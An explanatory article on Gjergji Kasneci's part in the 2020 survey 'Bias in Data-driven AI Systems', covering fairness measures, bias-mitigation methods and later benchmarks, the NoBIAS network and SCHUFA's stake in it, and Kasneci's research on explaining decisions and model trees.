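# Gjergji Kasneci and the 2020 survey "Bias in Data-driven AI Systems"

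## What is the survey, and what was Kasneci's part in it?

*Bias in Data-driven AI Systems*, by Ntoutsi, Fafalios and colleagues (2020), is an introductory survey of research on unfair decisions by artificial intelligence systems that learn from data. Eirini Ntoutsi, a computer scientist at the L3S Research Center and Leibniz University Hannover, led a group of 23 authors, who posted the text as a preprint on the open repository arXiv in January 2020. The journal *WIREs Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* accepted the survey on 31 December 2019, published it online on 3 February 2020 as the fourteen-page article *Bias in data-driven artificial intelligence systems*, and included it in the issue of 1 May.

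All but two of the authors worked at universities or public research institutes. The other two, Klaus Broelemann and Gjergji Kasneci, worked at SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, where Kasneci was chief technology officer. A credit bureau collects records of how people handle loans and bills, and sells lenders assessments of how likely a person is to pay.

### How a system learns decisions, and what the authors mean by bias

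Suppose a lender has records of 100,000 old loans. Each record contains the borrower's features, meaning what the lender knew at the time (income, age, address, other debts), and the outcome, meaning whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm searches for a formula that predicts the outcomes from the features with as few errors as possible. The lender then uses the formula to estimate each new applicant's chance of repaying from their features, and turns down anyone below a cut-off.

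No person writes the rule. The lender judges each applicant by what happened to earlier borrowers with similar records, so any imbalance in those records can carry over into the new decisions. Ntoutsi and colleagues point out that it also becomes harder to hold anyone responsible, because the solution comes from algorithms and complex data and no programmer has explicitly specified it.

"Bias in Data-driven AI Systems" defines bias as the "inclination or prejudice of a decision made by an AI system" for or against a person or group, especially in a way that people consider unfair. One of its opening examples is Google's ad-targeting tool, which showed women significantly fewer ads for highly paid jobs than it showed men.

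Machine learning researchers already used "bias" in a different sense. *Inductive bias* means the assumptions built into a particular model, and the classic example is a preference for the simplest formula that fits the data. Some such assumption is unavoidable because infinitely many formulas fit any finite set of records, and the algorithm has to choose one. Inductive bias is therefore not a fault in itself, and the survey is not about it.

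A *sensitive attribute* is a characteristic on which discrimination may rest, such as sex or ethnic origin. A *protected group* consists of people who share such an attribute and whom the law, or a formula for measuring fairness, protects. In the advertising example, the attribute is sex and the group is women. A *proxy* is a seemingly neutral feature that correlates with a sensitive attribute. Neighbourhood is the survey's example. In American cities it correlates so strongly with race that a rule about addresses can shut people of one race out of bank loans or same-day delivery without mentioning race. A lender therefore cannot make its formula fair just by deleting the column for ethnic origin, because the algorithm can use the address column to much the same effect.

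"Bias in Data-driven AI Systems" uses the word "bias" in two slightly different senses. In the abstract, it is a general term for problems in gathering or processing data that might lead to prejudiced decisions, while in the body it is a property of the decision itself. The second sense is more useful because an unbalanced dataset need not produce an unfair decision, and balancing it can do harm. Lung cancer, for instance, differs between women and men in its risk factors and course. An analyst who "corrected" the balance of the sexes in patient records could erase information doctors need, and the authors want such imbalances described and kept.

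### Three parts, each ending in law

The first part of the survey, on *understanding* bias, covers how bias arises in society, how it gets into data, and how researchers have tried to define fairness in formulas. The second, on *mitigating* bias, sorts technical remedies by whether they change the training data, the learning algorithm or the finished model. The third, on *accounting* for bias, covers careful data collection, formal descriptions of where a dataset is skewed and why, and methods for explaining a system's decisions afterwards in terms people can follow.

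Each part ends with a discussion of the law, mainly that of the European Union. The first discussion covers whether the law controls the selection of data at all, or only the discriminatory decisions that follow. The second covers whether it is legal to process people's ethnic origin to remove bias from a dataset. The third covers the difficulty of proving discrimination when nobody knows the reasons for a decision.

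This arrangement serves the survey's stated aim of giving a broad overview across disciplines and pointing towards technical approaches "well-grounded in a legal frame". "Bias in Data-driven AI Systems" says that earlier surveys had concentrated on machine ethics, on one sub-problem such as explaining opaque models, or on one setting such as the Web. It covers a wider range of topics in less depth. Many methods get a single sentence, and a reader who wants to know how well one of them works has to go to the original paper. The survey also connects computer science and law less closely than its aim might suggest. The legal passages come after the technical ones and consist largely of open questions, which was probably a fair reflection of the law in 2019.

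The authors call it "naive to believe that technological solutions will suffice", since the roots of the problem are not only technological, and they return to the point in their closing paragraph. This is notable because most of them are computer scientists, though the group also includes three researchers from GESIS, a German institute for the social sciences, and two from an institute for legal informatics in Hanover.

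### Kasneci's route to the subject

Before working on fairness, Kasneci studied knowledge bases, which are large stores of facts in a form that a computer can search and combine. His short CV from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), *Prof. Dr. Gjergji Kasneci*, begins with degrees in computer science and mathematics from Marburg in 2005 and a doctorate in 2009. He wrote the doctorate at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, where he worked on knowledge bases. He published one, YAGO, with Fabian Suchanek and Gerhard Weikum in 2007, and NAGA, a system for searching and ranking knowledge, followed in 2008. He then spent two years at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, working on reasoning with probabilities over knowledge bases, and led a group on Web mining at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam from 2011 to 2014.

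He joined SCHUFA in 2014 to run its innovation and strategic analysis division. According to an older University of Tübingen profile, *Prof. Dr. Gjergji Kasneci*, he was chief technology officer from April 2017 to April 2022.

For most of those years he was also a professor at the University of Tübingen. In March 2018 SCHUFA and the university signed a contract for joint research, and the company seconded him for an initial five years as an "Industry on Campus" professor, according to the university's press release *SCHUFA und Universität Tübingen kooperieren bei KI-Forschung* (2018). TUM puts the funding for the professorship at 1.3 million euros. The University of Tübingen says one of the partnership's questions was how to keep machine learning transparent and understandable to the people who use it. He led the university's Data Science and Analytics group until 2023, when TUM appointed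 him Professor of Responsible Data Science. He now describes his field as transparency, robustness, bias and fairness.

When the survey came out, Kasneci was both a company executive and the head of a university research group. He lists only the company on the survey, where his and Broelemann's affiliation is "Innovation Lab, SCHUFA Holding AG, Wiesbaden".

### What his name on the survey shows

Kasneci is 21st of the 23 authors. His position means little, because the list mostly groups authors by institution. The two authors from Pisa appear together, as do the three from GESIS and the two from SCHUFA. Steffen Staab, a senior researcher with posts at Southampton, Stuttgart and Hanover, is last.

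The preprint does not state who wrote which parts. The two authors from the legal institute seem likely to have worked on the legal passages, and someone from SCHUFA may well have contributed to the pages on explaining decisions, which cite two of Kasneci's own papers. But researchers often cite their colleagues' work, so the citations do not show who added them.

No sentence in the survey can be quoted as Kasneci's personal view. His authorship is still limited evidence of his opinions, because he put his name, and his employer's, to the whole text, including passages that a credit bureau might have preferred to see worded differently.

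### NoBIAS, and a credit bureau's place in it

"Bias in Data-driven AI Systems" acknowledges support from NoBIAS ("Artificial Intelligence without Bias"), a Marie Skłodowska-Curie Innovative Training Network. This type of EU grant funds a group of doctoral researchers across several organisations. NoBIAS ran from January 2020 to June 2024 and had places for fifteen doctoral researchers. Its coordinator, Wolfgang Nejdl of Hanover, also co-wrote the survey. On his Tübingen page, Kasneci calls the survey the "first multi-disciplinary publication from our EU 'NoBias' Project".

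That description is a little odd, since the journal accepted the article the day before the project began, so the survey cannot contain any of the network's results. It is better understood as an outline of what the network meant to study, and the wording supports this. The official project description, *Fair algorithms for artificial intelligence* on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds, opens with practically the same sentence as the survey's abstract and shares much of two other sentences with it. NoBIAS won its funding under a 2019 call for proposals, so the authors probably reused text from their application.

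The project description gives being denied credit as its first example of what can go wrong, ahead of jobs and medical treatment. The matching sentence in the survey's introduction includes only the job and the medical treatment. This small difference may just be the result of ordinary editing, and the authors do mention bank loans a few pages later.

The network was also structured like the survey. Alvarez, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2024), in *Policy advice and best practices on bias and fairness in AI*, a paper by the doctoral researchers and the survey co-author Salvatore Ruggieri, describe a design with three research objectives (understanding, mitigating and accounting for bias) and a "legal layer" that runs across all three. They aimed to combine techniques for different uses, and they say outright that they did not set out to build a single framework for managing bias.

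SCHUFA was the only company among NoBIAS's beneficiaries, the organisations that receive the grant. When the project started, NoBIAS described itself on its website as a consortium of eight organisations, "including a non-academic one", and it later listed nine beneficiaries on the same site, in *Publications*. Other firms, among them AstraZeneca, Vodafone and the German bank NORD/LB, took part as associated partners. Each doctoral researcher was linked to a partner organisation that applies AI in a field such as medicine, banking or recruitment, according to CORDIS's *Fairness awareness training helps researchers reduce AI bias*. One of the fifteen researchers, Xuan Zhao, gives SCHUFA as an address in a short version of the doctoral researchers' paper, *Policy Advice and Best Practices on Bias and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence*, by Alvarez, Bringas-Colmenarejo and colleagues (2024).

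According to CORDIS's *Project Results*, the official list of the network's reports, SCHUFA led the report on use cases, to which every member contributed. That report was to cover the application of NoBIAS research to real problems. SCHUFA also led the report on putting the third objective, accounting for bias, into practice, and participated in the corresponding research report, which the University of Pisa led.

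There is a good case for including a credit bureau in such a project. Ntoutsi and colleagues complain that the field lacks benchmark datasets that reflect real-world challenges and definitions of fairness that are realistic for a particular use. A credit bureau knows which records are missing, how much accuracy a lender will give up, and what refused customers ask, while a university laboratory has to guess. SCHUFA gets its data from banks, credit card issuers, leasing companies, online shops and others, many of which lose money when a customer fails to pay, so a method that works only on a tidy dataset would be of little use there.

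The same facts give SCHUFA a stake in the answers. If a court or a legislator decides that a lender must explain every refusal, or that a postcode is an unlawful proxy, SCHUFA and its customers bear the cost. Those customers also have a say in the company, as its supervisory board has included executives of Commerzbank, TeamBank and Targobank. The network was open about its own commercial aims. In CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the network's report to the Commission for 2020 and 2021, the stated reason for countering bias is to "produce business benefits while addressing related legal and ethical concerns". The two interests can coincide, since a score that misjudges a whole group also loses the lender good customers, but they conflict when the biased score is more profitable.

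It is hard to find a place where the company's interest has visibly distorted the survey, and at least one recommendation goes against that interest. Towards the end, the survey calls for outside scrutiny of algorithms to be as open as possible, "for example by permitting certain forms of reverse engineering". Reverse engineering means working out from the outside how a system reaches its results, and a business that sells scores has obvious reasons to dislike it.

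## How does the survey say bias arises, and how can it be measured and reduced?

Ntoutsi and colleagues start with institutional bias, in which a bank, school or court can favour one social group because most people in it follow existing norms, even if nobody intends the result. An algorithm that learns from the institution's records picks up those norms and adds bias of its own, because it can use only what someone has measured. For example, researchers overrated Twitter's part in social life because tweets are easy to collect. An organisation that relies on such a system also has a reason to gather more data of the same kind, sometimes by tracking people, which can shift power further in its favour. Ntoutsi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody fully understands how these effects interact.

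Deleting a sensitive attribute fails when other columns, such as address, act as proxies for it, and another of the survey's examples suggests that deletion can also do harm. Suppose that red cars are popular both with a minority and with aggressive drivers. An insurer notices that red cars have more accidents and charges their owners more, so members of the minority pay extra although they drive no worse than anyone else. If the data include ethnic origin, an analyst can compare red-car owners inside and outside the minority and see that the colour predicts accidents only among those outside it. Without that column, the mistake stays hidden. Ntoutsi and colleagues therefore note that keeping sensitive attributes in the data may help in designing fair models.

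Bias also comes from unrepresentative samples. Many large datasets are by-products of some other activity rather than statistical samples. Some people are more likely than others to end up in the records, and observers notice or report some events more readily than others. Commercial face recognition services, for instance, worked much better on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women. *Can We Trust Fair-AI?* (2023), a critique of the field by five Pisa researchers, including two of the survey's co-authors, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini, describes a particularly awkward gap in lenders' records. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so it never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid.

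Gaps like this can reinforce themselves. The survey's example is the over-representation of black people in drug-related arrests. If police patrol wherever past arrests cluster, they make more arrests there, and the new records seem to confirm the old ones. Similarly, a group that a lender refuses builds no record of repaying.

### Five families of fairness measures

By 2019 computer scientists had published more than 20 definitions of fairness. Ntoutsi and colleagues sort them into five families:

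- **Predicted outcome:** compare only the decisions. *Demographic parity* requires the same approval rate in each group.
- **Predicted and actual outcome:** compare the decisions with what happened. *Equalized odds* requires the same error rates in each group, both for good payers and for defaulters.
- **Predicted probability and actual outcome:** compare the estimated chances with what happened. Under *calibration*, a score of 70% means the same actual repayment rate in every group.
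- **Similarity:** treat similar individuals alike, using their other features as well as the sensitive attribute.
- **Causal reasoning:** draw a graph of which features influence which, and check whether the sensitive attribute affects the decision.

The first few can give different results, as an invented example shows. A lender has 100 applicants from group A, 60 of whom would repay, and 100 from group B, 30 of whom would repay. Its model approves 60 people in A and 30 in B.

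| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Good payers approved | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Approved applicants who repay | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Defaulters approved | 12 of 40 (30%) | 6 of 70 (8.6%) |

The model fails demographic parity badly, but good payers have the same chance of getting a loan in either group, and approved applicants are equally likely to repay. The model still fails equalized odds, because a defaulter in group A is more than three times as likely to get a loan as a defaulter in group B.

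A better algorithm could not simply remove the conflict. Write *p* for the share of a group that would repay, *t* for the share of good payers whom the model approves, and *v* for the share of approved applicants who repay. Per 100 applicants, the model approves 100*pt* good payers. Since they make up a share *v* of all approvals, it must also approve 100*pt*(1 − *v*)/*v* defaulters. Dividing by the 100(1 − *p*) defaulters in the group gives *f*, the share of defaulters who get a loan:

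*f* = *t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

In the example, *t* and *v* are both 0.8 in each group, but *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1.5 in A and 0.43 in B, so *f* must differ too. A lender that approves at least some good payers can equalise *t*, *v* and *f* only if the groups repay at the same rate or the model never approves a defaulter.

Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict in much the same way. A group's approval rate is *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*, where *p* is the share of borrowers who repay, *t* is the share of good payers approved, and *f* is the share of defaulters approved. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, their approval rates differ by the gap in repayment rates multiplied by (*t* − *f*). When repayment rates are unequal, approval rates match only if *t* equals *f*, but then the model approves defaulters as readily as good payers and is useless. Suppose the lender approves 15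 more defaulters in B to satisfy equalized odds. Both groups now have *f* = 30%, but B's approval rate is still only 45%, and 24 of its 45 approved borrowers repay.

Ruggieri and colleagues attribute the impossibility results to 2017 papers by Alexandra Chouldechova and by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan. The survey omits them. It says only that the merits of the measures are still under discussion, and cites a warning that enforcing some of them can harm the groups concerned.

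The omission matters for one of the survey's opening examples, COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Ntoutsi and colleagues write that COMPAS overestimated the risk of black defendants and underestimated that of white defendants. Read literally, this describes poor calibration. Ruggieri and colleagues instead write that COMPAS was equally calibrated for the groups but had unequal false positive rates, the same kind of conflict as in the loan example. People who did not go on to reoffend were more likely to get a high-risk prediction in one group than in the other.

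A lender cannot choose a measure by arithmetic alone, because the choice depends largely on why group B repays less often. If earlier lenders charged its members higher interest, their loans were harder to repay, and a model that accurately reproduces the 30% also reproduces the effect of that overcharging.

### Changing the data, the algorithm or the decisions

*Pre-processing* changes the training data. Some methods alter the recorded outcomes of borderline cases, and others draw a new sample. Reweighting, on which Kasneci later did research of his own, keeps every record but lets some count for more. The standard weight is

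P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

The weight is the share of records that a combination would have if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by its actual share. In the loan example, half of the 200 applicants belong to A and 45% of all applicants would repay, so unrelated features would put 22.5% of the records under "A, repaid". The actual share is 30%, so the weight is 0.75. The same calculation gives 1.375 for defaulters in A, 1.5 for good payers in B and 0.786 for defaulters in B. The 60 good payers in A now count as 45 and the 40 defaulters as 55. In B, the 30 good payers also count as 45 and the 70 defaulters as 55. Both groups now have a repayment rate of 45%, so the algorithm has much less to gain from guessing an applicant's group.

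But if the true rates are 60% and 30%, the new model will underestimate A's rate and overestimate B's. Ntoutsi and colleagues say the impact of reweighting, relabelling and resampling "is not well controlled". They mention a newer method, from Calmon and colleagues in 2017, that limits how much it distorts any single record.

*In-processing* changes the learning algorithm. Some methods add a constraint, so the algorithm looks for the most accurate formula whose error rates differ between groups by no more than a set amount. AdaFair, which the survey's co-authors Vasileios Iosifidis and Eirini Ntoutsi published in 2019, instead uses weights. It extends AdaBoost, an older algorithm that trains a series of very simple models. After each round, AdaBoost gives more weight to the records it got wrong, so they count for more in training the next model. It then combines the models' predictions by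 vote.

AdaFair also accounts for how fair the series has been so far. If the first ten models together refuse good payers in B more often than in A, the refused good payers in B gain extra weight in round eleven. It also minimises *balanced* error, the average of the error rates among good payers and among defaulters. When 95 of 100 borrowers repay, a model that approves everyone is wrong only 5% of the time, but its balanced error is 50%.

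*Post-processing* corrects the finished model or its decisions without changing the training. The simplest version uses a different cut-off score for each group. Suppose the lender wants equal approval rates without making more loans. It raises the cut-off in A and lowers it in B until 45 people pass in each group, which makes both approval rates 45%. If 9 of the 15 people who lose their loans in A would have repaid, and 4 of the 15 who gain one in B will repay, borrowers repay 67 of the 90 loans instead of 72. Good payers then have a 65% chance of approval in A and a 93% chance in B. The lender also has to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, which raises legal questions.

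### What later comparisons found

Ntoutsi and colleagues reported "no conclusive results" on which method was best in each category, or on whether it was better to intervene at one stage or all of them. The methods aimed at different fairness measures and suited different models, which made published results hard to compare. The authors asked for a systematic evaluation.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, supplied one for equalized odds. Researchers had widely assumed that group-specific cut-offs were too simple to be the best method, and hundreds of papers had offered improvements. Cruz and Hardt thought that many of the comparisons in these papers were unfair in two ways. The rival methods usually allowed a small gap in error rates, while researchers set the cut-offs to leave no gap. Exact equality reduces accuracy and can even require the lender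 to randomise some decisions. The rival methods also often started from a different underlying model, so a better result might have come from better predictions in general.

They addressed the second problem with "unprocessing". They took a model trained to be fair, dropped the fairness requirement, and chose the cut-off for each group that made the model as accurate as possible. This showed how good its underlying scores were.

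Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models on each of five datasets from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which had between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows each. The models covered 20 combinations of algorithm and fairness method, with 50 random settings for each. A sixth dataset and some variants brought the total to 11,000 models. Cruz and Hardt then picked the model that was most accurate after unprocessing, ignoring fairness, and applied group cut-offs to it at every permitted size of gap. Within the margin of error, the result matched or beat every other model on every dataset.

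The other methods still have value. On three of the five census datasets, a fairness method produced the most accurate model, possibly because some of these methods use far more computing time. Cruz and Hardt also tested only equal error rates, only on data in tables, and they take no position on whether anyone should equalise error rates. Their evidence is strong within those limits, and it has a theoretical explanation, because adjusting the cut-offs is close to the best possible correction when a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions. The older view, that in-processing typically achieves the best trade-off between fairness and usefulness, still appears in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026).

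In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) used a wider range of data. They collected 44 datasets and tested seven methods and an untreated baseline on 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, five times each. No method was consistently best, and the rankings changed from one dataset to the next. Often a method had almost no effect, changing the scores by no more than 0.01. One characteristic of the data influenced the results of all seven methods, namely how well the other features predicted the sensitive attribute, which is the proxy problem again. These findings are a reason not to expect one ranking to hold everywhere, but they do not refute Cruz and Hardt, because Simson and colleagues compared the methods without unprocessing them and applied their cut-offs to a simple model, logistic regression, whose scores may have been well short of the best possible.

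Group cut-offs can also widen the gaps they are meant to narrow. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied a standard software tool for setting them in eight evaluations, including two on loans. Where the original gap in positive predictions was above 20 percentage points, the tool narrowed it in 9 of 14 cases. Where the gap was below 5 points, the tool widened it in 3 of 4. The failures with large gaps came mostly from how the gaps were measured. When Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, the tool succeeded in 13 of the 14 cases. The evidence of harm is weak, since two of the three harmful cases concern types of farm business, which are not really protected groups.

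Narla's most useful result for a lender concerns Lending Club, an American loan company. One model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest, although they actually defaulted only 1.44 times as often. After the correction, the ratio was 0.97, close to parity, but the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quarter, up from under 4%, when the actual default rate was 20%. Part of the increase may come from the tool's different accuracy target, whose effect Narla did not test separately. The ratio alone would make the correction look successful, because it does not reflect how many defaults the model predicts overall.

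In practice, reducing bias usually leaves some group worse off. In *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025), all eight methods narrowed the gaps on tabular data by lowering approval rates for the privileged group and raising them for the other group. In image and language tasks, earlier studies had more often found that methods made results worse for both groups. But in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), which covers images and models that combine images and text, randomly altering the training images improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets. No specialised method consistently performed best, and carefully tuned ordinary training often did as well.

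### Language models

The survey came out before large language models became widespread, and its coverage of text is little more than a few lines about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that computers use to represent words. Researchers have since tested language models in two roles.

One use of a language model is to replace the lender's formula. The user describes an applicant in words, adds a few past cases as examples, and asks the model for a prediction. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, compared eight ways of choosing these examples with eight classical methods, on data about income, reoffending and credit. The classical methods left gaps 48% to 60% smaller, depending on the measure, and were 11% more accurate. On the credit data, with sex as the sensitive attribute, they averaged 81% accuracy and a gap of 1.2 percentage points in favourable predictions,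 against 67% and 3.7 points for the language model. There was little bias to remove in the credit data, as the untreated classical models had a gap of only 2.1 points.

Earlier papers had reported better results for language models, likely because, as Li and colleagues found, they used test data with equal numbers from each group and each outcome. When Li and colleagues switched from such a test set to one with natural proportions, the gaps grew by 36% to 138%. Most of their experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. GPT-5 and three other 2025 models also did worse than the classical methods, but only on the income data. Stronger models have appeared since.

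The other role is answering questions in conversation. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an office shared by a person who jogs after work and a person who uses a wheelchair. Asked which of the two is productive, a Llama model chose the jogger, although nothing in the question supports either answer. Xu and colleagues tried four kinds of prompt and four kinds of further training on seven models, and measured the share of unbiased answers. Prompts worked better than training, and for the Llama model they raised the share from 52% to an average of 78%, compared with 60% for training. Telling GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step and avoid bias raised its share from 47% to 92%. One training method meant to make models safer lowered another model's share from 81% to 47%.

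The scoring is lenient because it counts an answer that reverses the stereotype as unbiased, even when the question gives no grounds for that answer. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found no prompting strategy that consistently stopped models from carrying their existing biases into new tasks. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025), training aimed at a single kind of bias often changed other biases too, and in most runs it made the model significantly worse overall. Xu and colleagues tested mainly small models, so their percentages are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

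### The case against relying on debiasing

All these comparisons are based on the assumption that a smaller gap is fairer. Ruggieri and colleagues argue that the field pays too much attention to such averages, and support this with an experiment on one of the census datasets that Cruz and Hardt also used. They trained a model to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and measured how often it recognised high earners in each racial group compared with the population as a whole. Group-specific cut-offs reduced the average gap from 0.258 to 0.119.

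Then they looked at individual states. Asian people in Connecticut went from better than average before the correction to worse than average after it. In Idaho, people in the category "other races" went from well below average to well above. Accuracy fell by as much as 10% in some states. Some of these swings may be noise, because a few of the groups must be very small in some states, and Narla's results show how much that can distort a measurement. Even so, equal treatment on average does not imply equal treatment in each place. Setting separate cut-offs for five clusters of similar states reduced the average gap slightly, to 0.105.

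Ruggieri and colleagues still want to use these methods, alongside explanations, consultation with the people affected, and the option of passing doubtful cases to a human. Balayn and Gürses go further in *Beyond Debiasing*, a 2021 report that the digital rights network EDRi commissioned but did not adopt as its own position. They criticise EU policy documents that treated cleaner datasets as the main answer to discrimination by AI. Debiasing requires someone to decide which measure to equalise, for which groups, and how small a gap is acceptable. Balayn and Gürses argue that if the law requires only debiasing, the companies that supply the systems will make those decisions and in effect define discrimination. They also object that debiasing leaves out whether a system should exist at all, though they accept the technique for the narrow uses that suit it.

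The loan example supports at least the first part of this. A lender accused of bias for approving 60% of one group and 30% of the other can truthfully reply that it approves 80% of good payers in both groups, and no formula shows that the accuser's measure is better.

Ntoutsi and colleagues would agree with much of the criticism. They too doubt that technology will be enough, and they ask for socially acceptable definitions of fairness and for attention to the long-term effects of any intervention. They differ from Balayn and Gürses mainly over who should be in charge. The survey's closing paragraph makes it "a key responsibility of technology creators" to understand the limits of their technology and propose safeguards, with help from other disciplines. Balayn and Gürses want lawmakers to limit those creators' discretion, and to give the people affected a way to trigger independent audits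 and have harmful systems banned.

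## Which of Kasneci's own research is in the survey, and what did he do next?

The survey cites two papers by Kasneci, both about explaining decisions. His expertise is relevant to that passage, whoever wrote it. In 2023 and 2024, he published papers with Xuan Zhao on reducing bias, with funding from NoBIAS.

### Explaining a single decision

Ntoutsi and colleagues distinguish global explanations, local explanations and models that are transparent by design. A global explanation describes the logic of a whole model, usually through a simpler model that imitates it. A local explanation covers one decision, such as refusing an applicant. A transparent model is simple enough to read directly, so it needs no separate explanation.

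Kasneci and Gottron (2016), in *LICON*, developed a local method for neural networks. Such a network passes an applicant's features through layers of small units. Each unit adds up its inputs, with some counting more than others, and bends the total with a curved function. Because of these curves, an extra €1,000 of debt may matter a lot for one applicant and hardly at all for another. LICON replaces the network, for one applicant only, with a straight-line approximation:

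*f*(*x* + *d*) ≈ *f*(*x*) + *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *f*(*x*) is the network's output for an applicant with features *x*, *d*₁ is a small change in the first feature, and *s*₁ is the slope, or how fast the output rises with that feature. The formula is a first-order Taylor approximation. The algorithm works through the network layer by layer, multiplying the connection weights by the slope of each unit's curve and adding up the products. It produces a list of features, each with a positive or negative influence.

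The slopes are reliable only close to the applicant's actual values. A slope at €2,000 of debt is a good guide to what would happen at €2,100, but not at €20,000. In *PLAY* (2020), Dietl, Kasneci and colleagues therefore ran LICON at six values across the whole range of each feature and reported the average influence and how much it varied. In a test on invented data, both methods ranked four relevant features in the right order but misjudged a fifth, which was irrelevant to the outcome. In a check for bias, that kind of mistake could make a harmless model look as if it relied on sex, for example.

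Dietl and colleagues also used a public dataset about German borrowers. LICON and an ordinary linear regression both gave personal status a negative influence on the outcome and foreign-worker status a positive one. Dietl and colleagues counted this match as a success. But a model can discriminate even when the explanation of it is accurate, and they do not discuss whether a lender should use either feature.

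Ntoutsi and colleagues also report an objection by Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, who think such outputs may suit a modelling expert but not a layperson. Ntoutsi and colleagues speculate that future systems could present arguments for and against a decision, and a person could then inspect them.

### Model trees

Kasneci's other paper in the survey is *A Gradient-Based Split Criterion for Highly Accurate and Transparent Model Trees* (2018), which the survey cites under 2019. Broelemann and Kasneci wanted to make simple, transparent models accurate enough that fewer developers would need opaque ones.

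A *model tree* sorts cases with a few rules and has a simple model in each *leaf*, the end of a branch. A lender's tree might split applicants only by whether they are self-employed, giving it two leaves. Each leaf could hold a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. Savings could then count for more among the self-employed than among employees, whereas a single logistic regression with the same features would give savings the same weight for both groups.

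The difficult part is choosing the rule. Older methods pick the one that best separates good payers from defaulters, which can leave little for the models in the leaves to do. Ideally, the algorithm would train two new models for every possible rule and see which pair made the smallest errors, but this takes so long that an earlier method tested only five cut-offs per feature. Broelemann and Kasneci estimate the improvement instead:

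1. Train one model on all the records that reach this point in the tree.
2. For each record, calculate the *gradient*, which describes how the model's error on that record would change if each of its weights changed slightly.
3. For each possible rule, add up the gradients of the records on either side.
4. Choose the rule with the highest score, and only then train a new model for each side.

If a rule puts the records *S* on one side and the records *R* on the other, its score is

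|*G*(*S*)|² / *n*(*S*) + |*G*(*R*)|² / *n*(*R*)

where *G* is the sum of the gradients and *n* is the number of records. Training has already made the first model as good as possible for all the records together, so their gradients add up to roughly zero. They need not do so on each side. If the records in *S* pull a weight up and those in *R* pull it down, two models will fit better than one. The formula comes from imagining a single small training step on each side. A step against the average gradient of *S* reduces the error on *S* by an amount proportional to |*G*(*S*)|²/*n*(*S*), and the same goes for *R*.

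Suppose the model has one weight and there are 100 borrowers. The self-employment rule splits them into groups of 40 and 60, with gradient sums of +12 and −12, so its score is 144/40 + 144/60 = 6. An age rule splits them into two groups of 50, with sums of +3 and −3, and scores 0.36, so the algorithm picks self-employment. It can test every cut-off for a feature with little computation, because it sorts the records by that feature and updates the two sums as the cut-off moves. An improved version also rescales the features on each side of the split, since the gradients depend on how the data are scaled.

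Broelemann and Kasneci tested the trees on eight public datasets. The table shows results for three of them, where the "new" tree is the improved version. Each figure is the percentage chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen case with the outcome (such as a defaulter) above a randomly chosen case without it, so 50 is no better than guessing. XGBoost is an accurate but opaque method that combines many trees.

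| | Credit card default | Company bankruptcy | Census income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 71.7 | 80.8 | 94.1 |
| Decision tree | 73.8 | 85.0 | 89.6 |
| Older model tree, one level | 72.1 | 82.2 | 93.9 |
| New model tree, one level | 74.4 | 88.6 | 93.9 |
| Older model tree, three levels | 75.1 | 90.7 | 93.7 |
| New model tree, three levels | 75.6 | 91.2 | 93.3 |
| XGBoost | 76.2 | 93.2 | 94.7 |

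On the credit card data, a single rule closes 60% of the gap between logistic regression and XGBoost. The new way of choosing rules helps most in trees this small, and with three levels it leads the older way by only half a point. On the census data, plain logistic regression beats every model tree. On data about breast cancer and Olympic athletes, the new three-level trees beat XGBoost.

Greater accuracy makes the model somewhat less transparent. A tree with three levels can have eight leaves, and the credit card data have 33 columns, so the whole model may contain 264 feature weights. Explaining one customer's result still takes only three rules and 33 weights.

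Someone who reads such a tree can see whether it uses sex and whether it applies different standards to people in different leaves. The weights do not show whether an address stands in for ethnic origin, how often the model is wrong about each group, or who is missing from the records. An analyst needs data about the groups to find these things out. Broelemann and Kasneci did not measure bias.

### When the explanations are biased

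Kasneci later connected the two subjects in *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025), on which he is the last author. The paper examines whether explanations are equally good for men and women. If a lender's staff rely on explanations to catch a model's mistakes, they will miss more of the mistakes that affect the group with worse explanations.

Dhaini and colleagues tested six explanation methods on five language models, partly with pairs of sentences that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". One of their seven measures removes the words an explanation marks as important and checks how far the model's confidence falls. If it hardly falls, the explanation has probably picked the wrong words. Of 5,040 combinations of data, model, method, measure and random starting point, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference between the sexes, compared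 with about 5% expected by chance. Models they trained from scratch, only on balanced sentence pairs, still showed such differences in more than 80% of runs. They conclude that the explanation methods themselves contribute to the problem.

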